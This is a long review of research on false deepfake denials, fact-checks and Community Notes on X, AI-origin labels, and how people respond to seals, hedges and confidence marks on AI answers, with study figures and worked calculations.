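In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it premature to conclude that video is safe from false denials. In early 2024 they showed German participants a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim, based on the uncertainty strategy, that the video was a deepfake.

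Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. Judging by the test statistics, that is slightly more than one standard deviation, or about five times the gains that Schiff and colleagues found for text. Average ratings were 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology for one politician, and 4.07 and 3.01 for the other.

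Much of the gap may have come from the apology. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that the video is real and admits to a failing directly relevant to leadership. The ratings would therefore differ even if the deepfake claim persuaded nobody, and without a group that saw no response, we can't tell how much each statement changed them. But the choice of comparison can't explain everything, since Schiff and colleagues also compared a false claim with an apology and found a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations. Apologising for an offensive remark may win back some respect, unlike admitting to drunkenness.

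The deepfake claim made people doubt the video, raising its average rating by about 0.9 points on a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated). But this doubt seems to explain only a small part of the politicians' gain. The researchers attributed about 0.2 of the 1.2 points to greater belief that the video was fake, though that split is less certain than the total.

Participants were also unsure about the video even after the politician had supposedly apologised for what it showed. For one of the politicians, they gave it an average of 4.09, where 4 meant "undecided". The question came after a definition of deepfakes, which may have made people suspicious.

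The sample limits what we can conclude about voters. Of the 226 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded 44 for careless answers. The remaining 182 had an average age of 30, and 63% were students. They had probably never heard of either politician and could not vote for them. This removed party loyalty from the experiment, as the researchers intended, but it also removed nearly everything else a voter might use to judge a denial, such as the politician's record of honesty. Some participants may have found it hard to judge slurred speech in a foreign language.

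The two studies differ in comparison group, outcome, scandal, country and date, and any of these differences could explain why one found a large dividend for video and the other almost none. Repeating the American video experiment today, with separate groups for no response, a plain denial and an apology, would narrow down the possible explanations considerably.

### A fact-check that lies

Someone other than the person in a genuine video can falsely claim that it is fake. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Commission official, promoted the European Green Deal, a set of climate policies. Some participants read a made-up fact-check either straight away or three days later, while a control group never read one. One version of the fact-check said that the video contained inaccurate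 claims, and the other said that the "climate lobby" had used AI to make Timmermans say things he never said.

Both versions of the fact-check made the genuine video seem less credible, and people who had read one at the start still found the video less credible three days later. The published article shows the group averages only in a graph, but a pretest with 108 people gives an idea of the size of the effect. The video's average credibility rating in the pretest was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check, 3.84 after one that called it inaccurate and 3.78 after one that called it fake.

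Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it did about as much damage. An accusation may work by prompting people to look for faults, even if they don't believe it. The effect was larger at first among people who thought climate change was urgent, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that supporters of climate policy may care more about accuracy and so take corrections seriously, even false ones.

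The accusations did not detectably change support for the Green Deal. Similarly, an AI label made a policy article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy.

The size of the effect is uncertain because two groups that had seen the same material in the first round, with no fact-check, rated the video differently. Chance differences between groups were evidently large enough to affect the results.

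This result also complicates the remedy that worked in the American experiment. A fact-check can confirm that a genuine recording is real, but someone can write a forged fact-check in minutes, and a reader who trusts the format may not check who published it.

### Do verification tools make denial easier?

A false denial works best on people who already suspect fakes everywhere, and tools meant to protect people may add to that suspicion. The clearest evidence comes from studies of general warnings. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told some participants that AI can now produce realistic fake videos. The warning made people more likely to disbelieve the clips they then saw, whether real or fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning also weakened the effect of a genuine confession.

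A better-known result is harder to interpret. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, told 365 people in the UK that at least one of five clips of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, when exactly one was. Only 21.6% of participants picked just that clip, and 45% picked more than one. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made people suspect the genuine clips too.

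The warning may have led people to dismiss genuine clips as fake, but the experiment can't show this. The words "at least one" could lead people to choose several clips, and no unwarned group had to pick out the fakes. Two unwarned groups were instead asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. Of those who had seen the deepfake, 32.9% said yes, compared with 34.1% of those who had seen only genuine clips.

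Ordinary mistakes could also explain why so many participants called a genuine clip fake. Suppose somebody judges each clip correctly 65% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the detection software that Lewis and colleagues cite. If the mistakes are independent, that person will call at least one of four genuine clips fake 82% of the time. In the experiment, 78.4% of participants did. The result is therefore only weak evidence that warnings make people more suspicious, though it is good evidence that telling them to look harder doesn't make them good at spotting fakes.

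People mistake real pictures for fake ones even without a warning. Adena and colleagues asked participants whether the picture beside a news article was AI-generated. Of those who had seen a real photograph from a protest in California, 47.2% said yes. Adding the news agency's credit under the photograph lowered this to 42.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had seen a synthetic picture labelled as such, only 51.6% said yes.

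These answers are close to what chance would produce, and most were probably guesses. Participants had to say yes or no, with no option for "unsure", and many might never have doubted the photograph if nobody had asked. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly half of the British public thinks real news photographs are fake. But people who are guessing have no firm belief that a liar would need to overcome to convince them a real photograph is fake. This experiment didn't test whether a denial would convince them.

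When people do guess, their politics influences their answer. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, asked Americans in autumn 2020 to sort eight political videos into real and fake. Participants often mistook an authentic video for a deepfake if it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives the figures for two genuine clips, one of President Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election and one of President Trump urging people to take care during the pandemic.

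| Genuine clip | Republicans who thought it was real | Democrats who thought it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Obama and the Russian president | 50% | 20% |
| Trump on Covid-19 | 81% | 58% |

Nobody had told these participants that the clips were fake. They seem to have judged them by whether the politician would do such a thing. Their answers about actual deepfakes show the same habit: 89% recognised a fake in which Trump announced his resignation, but only 21% recognised one in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about tax. Judging by plausibility is reasonable, but it makes scandals easy for loyal supporters to dismiss, because scandals are almost always surprising. Some of the gap between the parties may simply be because Republicans were more likely to have seen the Obama clip on the news and Democrats were less likely to have followed Trump's briefings.

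Provenance records could protect a genuine recording from a false denial, but they may make genuine recordings without signatures easier to dismiss. Suppose that 90 of 100 recordings are genuine and none is signed, so an unsigned recording has a 90% chance of being genuine. If 81 of the genuine ones are then signed, 9 genuine recordings and 10 fakes remain unsigned, and the chance falls to 47%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "a price on not signing". That may be fair to a television company with modern cameras, but it is much less fair to a witness with an old phone or someone who has to stay anonymous.

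None of these studies combined a general warning or an AI label with a politician's false denial, so the claim that verification tools increase the liar's dividend is still an inference. An experiment could test it by showing half the participants a general warning about deepfakes, then showing everyone a genuine video and a denial. Until someone runs one, it is safer to check particular recordings and publish the results, including when the recordings are real. General warnings cast doubt on everything, whereas a fact-check that confirmed a particular story removed the small benefit the politician had gained from the denial.

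### A leaked recording in Sudan

In the summer of 2023, a few months into Sudan's civil war, social media users shared a recording in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men expressed controversial views about the 2018 revolution and several political leaders. On 16 July, Ardol posted a joint statement on Twitter that called the recording AI-generated. He argued that samples of the men's voices were publicly available and that it was now easy to imitate anyone, "even those who are deceased". He also blamed political rivals for the alleged fake, so he used both strategies from the American experiments.

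*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) cites investigations that found the recording was authentic. Mohamed analysed 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's post. Of these, 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement, 2.9% were uncertain and 1.9% believed him. The most common reason Mohamed identified was that AI could not have made the recording (35.2% of reasons). One commenter pointed to a navigation device in the background and said that AI could not yet make voices overlap as they did in the recording. Others demanded that Ardol take responsibility for what he had said (23.4%) or said that they already knew what he was like (16.4%).

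The liar's dividend seems to have been close to zero among these commenters, but they don't represent the Sudanese public well. People who reply to a politician's post are often hostile to him, and the most-liked comments are the ones the crowd already agrees with. The "distrust" category also included any objection to the post, not only the view that the recording was real.

Another of Mohamed's cases suggests that much of the distrust was personal. In March 2024, a news presenter posted an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief. Of 106 popular comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post, but only about a tenth of the reasons concerned AI. Far more commenters objected to the presenter himself, and some believed the recording and defended what the general appeared to say. Commenters reached the right conclusion in both cases, but often for reasons that didn't depend on whether the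 material was genuine.

The investigations established that Ardol's recording was genuine, which gives journalists and historians more reliable evidence than the comments. Mohamed did not measure whether this changed anyone's mind, and most commenters gave reasons that didn't depend on the findings. Such findings will matter more in future cases, because AI can now imitate the overlapping voices and background noise that helped convince people in 2023.

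## Do the effects hold on real platforms and over time?

Most of the effects described so far come from surveys, which probably make labels look more effective than they are in daily life. Paid participants notice labels that someone scrolling through a feed would miss. Some participants guess that the researchers want them to doubt labelled posts, and answer accordingly. Participants also answer before they have had time to forget the label.

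Asking people what they would share could also bias the results in either direction. Their answers have no consequences, so they may exaggerate how responsible they would be, which would inflate a warning's measured effect. But they don't face the embarrassment of sharing a post marked false in front of their friends, which would shrink it. A single session can't show whether people tire of labels or whether the effects of repeated warnings add up.

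Surveys also usually label half or more of the false items, a far larger share than platforms do. They therefore overstate the spillover onto unlabelled items, if people on a real platform realise how few posts have been checked. They may understate the effect on labelled items, because a rare label stands out.

Field studies, which observe people on real platforms, show the combined effect of these errors. In one, NewsGuard's ratings had no detectable average effect on beliefs when people saw them in their own browsers. The richest field evidence is about Community Notes on X.

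### How a note gets published

A registered contributor proposes a note on a post, usually with a source, and other contributors rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp could publish whatever it liked. The algorithm instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it works. All of them worked at Twitter. The algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

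predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average generosity of all raters, and i_u is how much more or less generous this rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm works out from past ratings alone. If both are on the same side, their product is positive, so the algorithm predicts a good rating, and that rating adds little to the note's helpfulness score. The remaining term, i_n, is that score.

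Suppose a note corrects a Republican senator. If only people who usually like such notes rate it highly, the algorithm can attribute their ratings to viewpoint. High ratings from people on both sides can't be explained that way, so they raise the note's score, i_n. The note becomes eligible for publication when i_n reaches 0.40, provided it passes some other tests, including one that excludes notes whose viewpoint is too far to one side.

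This caution delays notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X recalculates the scores every hour and in effect gives every new note about nine imaginary ratings of zero. A note with 10 real ratings therefore needs them to average 0.76 above what raters' generosity and viewpoint predict, whereas a note with 50 needs only 0.47. X briefly holds back a successful note before showing it to everyone, and can still stop showing it until two weeks after it was written.

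X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte examined more than half a million unpublished notes that had passed all the main tests except the helpfulness score. A third of them needed only more ratings of the same quality to pass that test too. Many will never get them. Among the older notes in this third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

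The shortage of ratings is getting worse. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of proposed notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), which implies that the total number of ratings barely changed. AI programs can now write notes too, but R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that these notes go through the same human rating process, so they add to the number waiting for ratings.

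Contributors are also less likely to take on posts that are hard to fact-check. In *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), the hardest posts had a 5.0% chance of receiving a public note, compared with 9.3% for the easiest. An obvious hoax may therefore be more likely to get a note than a plausible falsehood that more people believe.

### What happens after a note appears

Three studies estimate how a note affects a post's spread, each using a different comparison. Wojcik and colleagues randomly chose which Twitter users saw notes during normal use of the app. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 6,757 posts that had public notes with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of posts without public notes whose spread matched the noted post's until the note appeared.

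Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, paired posts that had public notes with similar posts that didn't. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how much reposting changed in each group from the four hours before the note to the twelve hours after it.

| Study | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's life |
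|---|---|---|
| Wojcik and colleagues | Users 25–34% less likely to like or repost | n/a |
| Slaughter and colleagues | Reposts down 46%, likes 44%, views 13.5% | Reposts down 12%, likes 13%, views 5.5% |
| Chuai and colleagues (2026) | Reposts down 61.2% | Reposts down 14.9% (first 36 hours) |

The randomised result is close to the 24.7% fall in willingness to share in Martel and Rand's pooled surveys. Surveys may therefore be a fair guide to sharing on real platforms, although the comparison is imperfect because notes, unlike most survey warnings, include reasons.

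The two larger estimates may partly reflect how posts spread. The randomised test measured each user's own decision, while the other studies counted every later repost. If everyone who sees a note is 30% less likely to repost, direct reposts fall by 30%. Reposts by people who saw the post only through one of those reposts fall by 51%, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Reposts should therefore fall most at the far end of a chain of sharing. Slaughter and colleagues found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains than posts with similar reach, though the chains were no narrower. In the 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues, the reduction in reposts grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. This explanation is an inference, and X's recommendation system could also amplify an early fall in engagement.

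Neither of the larger estimates comes from random assignment, so something other than the notes may explain part of the effect. A note becomes public once enough raters agree on it, and news reports and angry replies may be discrediting the post at the same time. Statistical checks by Chuai and colleagues make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

Reposting fell by almost the same amount among people on the left (62.5%) and right (62.6%). It fell more among people who had never interacted with the post's author (68.2%) than among those who had (58.6%), so notes probably work less well on a celebrity's devoted followers.

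Some authors delete their posts in response to notes. Chuai and colleagues compared posts with notes scoring just above and just below the 0.40 threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. The odds of deletion were 94.3% higher above the threshold. The University of Rochester reports a separate study in which authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when its note was public. A 94.3% rise in the odds is a smaller rise in the probability, so the two figures are closer than they look.

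### Why the total reduction is so much smaller

A note can reduce only the views that come after it. If s is the share of a post's views that would come after the note, and r is the reduction in those views, the total reduction is s × r. Slaughter and colleagues found average reductions of 13.5% after the note and 5.5% overall, which imply that roughly 41% of views were still to come when the typical note appeared.

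If a false post would get 100,000 views without a note, and the note appears after the first 59,000, it prevents 13.5% of the remaining 41,000 views, or about 5,500. At the same percentage, a note that appeared after 20,000 views would prevent 10,800, and even one that was there from the start would prevent only 13,500. The number of views prevented understates the benefit, though, because in the first case the roughly 35,500 later views that still happen come with a correction, unlike the first 59,000.

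Notes affect reposts more strongly, so speed matters even more for reposts. In the 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts typically received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours. The researchers estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, reposts would have fallen by 52.3% overall. Notes that appeared more than 24 hours after the post made no detectable difference to total reposts.

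In an earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) compared tweets from before and after Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022 and elsewhere that December. They found no evidence that the launch reduced overall reposts or likes of misleading tweets, and suggested that notes came too late.

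Overlapping teams reported both a large effect of Community Notes and none, which *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) calls curious. The teams measured different outcomes. The large effect is on reposts after a note appears, while the roll-out study, which found no effect, measured a tweet's total engagement in the programme's first months. A fall of a few per cent in that total would be hard to detect because some tweets spread thousands of times further than others.

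The 14.9% reduction applies only to posts that received a public note. ISD, a think tank that studies online extremism and disinformation, found that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 received one, after an average of 46 hours. If notes reduce reposts by 14.9% on one in ten false posts, and all the posts are equally popular, total reposts of false posts fall by about 1.5%. This estimate is only an illustration because it combines two very different samples.

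### Do notes change minds?

None of these field studies measured what people believed, and people may stop sharing a claim but still believe it. The evidence on belief comes from surveys, which are prone to bias.

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users, showing some of them misleading tweets with notes and others misleading tweets without notes. Notes selected by the algorithm made people about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The share who strongly disagreed with the claim rose from 29% to 44%.

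But the notes did not detectably change how *accurate* people said the tweet was. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific fact is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth. Studies that measure only perceived accuracy could therefore miss a change in belief.

Notes also seem to change belief in marked posts more than short flags do. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, 1,810 Americans rated how misleading 36 posts were. Notes raised the ratings of misleading posts by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for flags from experts. But flags lowered the ratings of accurate posts, which had no marks, by 5.2 points, compared with 3.2 for notes. The gap between misleading and accurate posts therefore grew by 12.8 points with notes and 12.3 with expert flags, a difference that could easily be chance.

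Every misleading post in those groups was marked, but most misleading posts on X have no note, so unmarked posts on X deserve less trust.

Linking to related news articles is simpler than adding a community note and may work as well. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* reports that Kankham and Hou found both reduced belief in misleading posts. Notes worked better against positive rumours, and articles against negative ones. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) concludes that there is still too little data to judge how well notes counter misinformation, and cites evidence that notes attract angrier replies.

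### AI-origin labels outside the laboratory

There is much less field evidence on AI-origin labels, and it concerns engagement, not belief. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2025) combines an analysis of TikTok data from after the platform introduced AI disclosures with six experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement, mainly because viewers felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have made less effort. The drop was smaller when there were signs that the creator had worked hard.

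*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. But it compared existing posts, about half of which had no label, and creators who disclose their use of AI may differ from those who don't. For example, if creators who disclose make better videos, the higher quality could offset a drop in engagement caused by the label.

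Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the label. Copenhagen Business School describes studies by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer in which identical content attracted less engagement when it was labelled "AI-generated". Engagement fell substantially for content made entirely with AI, but much less for content that AI had only enhanced. These studies seem to have been experiments rather than observations of a live platform, but they support the TikTok finding.

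A drop in likes doesn't show that viewers believed a video less. Someone may scroll past a labelled cartoon of a dancing cat because they find AI cartoons dull. But the drop in likes gives creators another reason not to disclose their use of AI, as *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out.

No field study of platforms under China's labelling mandate seems to have been published yet. Gong and colleagues found that uncertain labels made people want to avoid videos, but their experiments used simulated posts. The mandate began on 1 September 2025, so researchers could compare engagement with AI videos before and after that date, using human-made videos as a control. They would need to identify the unlabelled AI videos from before the mandate, which the platforms are best placed to do.

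### How long do the effects last?

The growing effect of notes over twelve hours is not evidence of how long people remember them, because different people see the post each hour. Researchers have to question the same people again to find out how long a correction's effect lasts.

The follow-ups described above give mixed results. The Olympic fact-checks that Wack and colleagues tested had a lasting effect on belief in true statements but hardly any on belief in false rumours. The false fact-check that Hameleers and Marquart tested still hurt people's impression of a video after three days. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in several countries that found professional fact-checks had lasting effects. Perhaps people remember a fact, or a bad impression of one video, more easily than they remember which rumours were false.

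A correction only needs to last as long as the falsehood's effect. The damage that deepfakes did to politicians' reputations had mostly gone within a week. This makes follow-up results easy to misread. Suppose two groups see a false claim, only one sees a correction, and two weeks later their beliefs no longer differ. The corrected group may have forgotten the correction, or the other group may have forgotten the claim. To tell which, researchers need a third group that never saw the claim. People dropping out before the second survey can also distort the results, particularly if those who found the correction annoying are less likely to return.

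There is little sign so far that the public has tired of Community Notes. Chuai and colleagues found that the effect of a note on reposting tended to grow in the months after the October 2022 launch. Notes also began to appear sooner over that time, and sooner notes work better, so improvements to the programme could have hidden some fatigue. The result may not apply to an identical "AI-generated" tag on many videos, because each note has its own text and few posts carry one.

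### What only the platforms can see

Much of the field evidence comes from X, partly because X publishes the code and data for Community Notes, but outsiders still can't see which users read a note. When Chuai and colleagues studied deletions, they could see from X's data whether an author had deleted a post but not when, so they had to compare posts on either side of the publication threshold.

Other companies reveal less. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page that it also looks for agreement among people who normally disagree, but its algorithm isn't public. According to Laprevotte, Meta reports publishing 6% of proposed notes. Chuai and colleagues cite internal Meta data in which labels on false election posts reduced sharing by about 8%. They also cite a company claim that labelling false posts and showing them to fewer people reduced later sharing by about 80%. The 80% figure doesn't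 isolate the effect of the labels, because showing a post to fewer people would reduce sharing even if nobody read the label.

A platform could answer several of these questions with one experiment. It could hide notes or AI labels from a random 1% of users for a month, then ask them and a sample of other users about the claims, immediately and again two weeks later. Twitter has already run the first half of this experiment by randomly withholding notes from some users and counting their likes and reposts.

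## How do people read seals, scores and error warnings on AI systems?

A certification seal on an AI system, or a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", applies to every answer the system gives, whereas a label on a post applies only to that post. People who see the seal or warning still have to decide which answers to believe.

### When is trust well placed?

Many studies measure only whether a mark raises or lowers trust, but neither is good in itself. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. A better test, similar to discernment, is whether a warning reduces people's reliance on wrong answers more than it reduces their reliance on right ones.

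A warning can pass this test and still make people less accurate. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right a share q of the time. A warning lowers the rate at which people follow its wrong answers by W points, and the rate for its right answers by R points. The share of questions people get right then changes by:

(1 − q)W − qR

Suppose a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer and 5 points less likely to accept a right one. They have become more selective. But if the system is right 90% of the time, the share of questions they get right falls by 3.5 percentage points, because they see nine right answers for every wrong one. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but someone checking a drug dose might be willing to reject several right answers to avoid one wrong one.

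### Seals and trust scores

A company can earn a certification seal for an AI product by passing an audit. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues asked 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population in age and gender, to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100. Each person picked one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. After rating both, they read about an existing Swiss seal, the Digital Trust Label, and rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it.

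Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems also rose. But the study had no control group, so the seal may not have caused all of these increases.

People may also think the seal covers more than it does. Its 35 criteria concern security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. "Reliability" includes keeping the service running, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the AI is usually right. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that the seal had no measure of accuracy and warned that the seal could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected.

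*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust did rise when people trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is sensible because a seal is only as reliable as the audit behind it, though people may trust an institution for reasons unrelated to how well it audits AI. Participants most wanted somebody to verify the system, yet of the different kinds of seal, they understood verification seals least.

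Graded labels carry more information than seals. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Most carried a traffic-light label whose colour showed how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance and willingness to use the products rose from red to yellow to green. Advertising slogans made no difference to trust.

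Participants rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow light, so if the scheme were voluntary, a company expecting a red light would do better to leave the label off. People might become more suspicious of unlabelled products once labels were common, but this experiment was too short to show that.

These studies don't show that seals or scores help people tell good systems from bad ones. Scharowski and colleagues described systems that didn't exist, and Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random to products that participants couldn't try. People understood that green was better than red, but had almost no other information to judge by. A stronger test would let people use two chatbots, one right 95% of the time and the other 70%. Researchers would put the seal on the better chatbot for half the participants and on the worse one for the rest, then count how many wrong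 answers each group accepted.

### Notices that never change

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong. It can improve people's judgement only if it gets them to check the answers and they are able to find the mistakes.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested a notice encouraging people to verify AI advice. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. A control group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with the notice, advice with the uncertain words highlighted, or advice that left them to work out the recommended answer themselves.

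These measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally less likely to follow good advice too. Only the notice improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, and only for the logic questions, possibly because people can reread a logical argument and find the flaw but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. There were only two questions of each kind, so the difference could also come from the particular questions.

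ChatGPT's own notice had no detectable effect in an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, in which participants read a misleading article about economics. In the study by Bo and colleagues, participants saw the notice on only four questions, but regular users see it every day and may stop reading it.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A hedge on particular answers can show people which ones to check. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this in September 2023 with 404 Americans, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any sources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no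 information about whether an answer was right.

People who saw first-person hedges in an AI search engine's answers agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for those who saw no hedges. They were also less inclined to trust the system and answered more questions correctly (72.8%, compared with 63.9%). General hedges changed agreement and accuracy in the same directions, but those differences could be due to chance. People who never saw the AI's answers got 74.2% right, so the first-person hedges roughly undid the harm from a search engine that was wrong half the time.

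An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

| Wording | Right answer, no hedge | Right answer, hedge | Wrong answer, no hedge | Wrong answer, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| General | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge lowered agreement with the AI more when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The first-person wording was more selective, lowering agreement by 8.4 points for wrong answers and 3.0 points for right ones. But after a first-person hedge, people still gave the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with about 35% for people who never saw the AI's answer.

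First-person hedges may also have made people more careful about answers that had no hedge. People who saw these hedges on some answers agreed with 56.4% of the unhedged wrong answers, compared with 67.0% among people who saw no hedges. These results show no sign of an implied truth effect, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this comparison directly.

With these figures, the formula above implies that a first-person hedge raises people's accuracy only if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right. For a general hedge, the limit is about 57%. Both limits are uncertain, because they come from eight questions and differences that could partly be chance. But they suggest that hedging every answer might have helped with a system that was right half the time and would do harm with a much better one. The fact-checking chatbots that He and colleagues built on GPT-5.1 were right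 on 80% to 91% of headlines, so a hedge would help their users only if it appeared mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

### High confidence, low confidence

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing an AI's confidence in its answer, in a much larger survey experiment with 5,151 American users of generative AI in June 2025. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or a blood pressure drug, either correctly or incorrectly. One wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day. Some screenshots had no mark, some showed only sources, and the rest showed a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a hedge.

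On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The marks had no detectably different effect on right and wrong answers, so they didn't make people better at spotting mistakes for themselves. Such marks would improve people's judgement only to the extent that the marks were accurate.

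Right answers were rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, a gap almost exactly as large as the one between answers marked high and low confidence. A wrong answer marked as high confidence would therefore look about as accurate as a right answer marked as low confidence. People were rating a screenshot, and they might pay more attention to the marks if they had to act on the answer.

People disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young Americans, some of whom took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One said high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who reads "85%" that way will check less than someone who expects about one answer in seven to be wrong.

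More detailed marks of uncertainty can make matters worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks on individual words or word fragments, marks on the relations within an answer, and a single mark for the whole answer. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links, do fewer web searches, and rely more on the AI and its uncertainty information. Some people seem to treat a sign of doubt as a check the AI has already done for them, rather than as a reason to check elsewhere.

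### Telling people that a detector makes mistakes

Platforms could also tell users that their AI-origin labels come from a detector that is sometimes wrong. A survey experiment in Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, asks respondents to imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically, and tells half of them that the system misses some AI content and wrongly labels some human work.

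But the respondents were characters simulated by a language model. The researchers used them to find badly worded questions, and don't present their answers as a substitute for people's. Six real people also piloted the survey, three in each group, which is far too few to measure an effect. The paper therefore provides no evidence about how people react to learning that a detector makes mistakes.

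A warning that "our detector can make mistakes" is hard to use without the error rates, because the right reaction depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, and a detector labels 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 human-made posts. Only 64% of the labelled posts are AI-made, so users should treat a label with some caution. But only about 2% of the unlabelled posts are AI-made, so a missing label is good evidence that a person made the post.

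The closest evidence from real people comes from experiments by Gong and colleagues, in which the label "Suspected AI, please verify" made viewers more inclined to avoid videos. That label expressed doubt about whether a particular video was AI-generated. Telling people how often a detector is wrong might affect them differently.

### Evaluation reports and incident notices

AI companies and outside evaluators also publish safety scores, evaluation reports and notices about things that have gone wrong. None of the experiments described here showed any of these to members of the public. Pfeuffer's traffic light resembles a safety score, but it rated imaginary household products and was not based on a real evaluation.

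Warren and colleagues ended their experiment by telling participants whether the chatbot's answer had been right, which gives a hint of how people might react to incident notices. Among those who had seen a sign of confidence, learning that the answer was wrong cut trust by 1.42 points on the five-point scale, while learning that it was right raised trust by only 0.45. After this feedback, the type of mark people had seen no longer made a detectable difference.

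Trust fell more when a wrong answer had been marked as high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that the mark had raised expectations, which the answer then failed to meet. Trust in those answers may also have started higher and so had further to fall.

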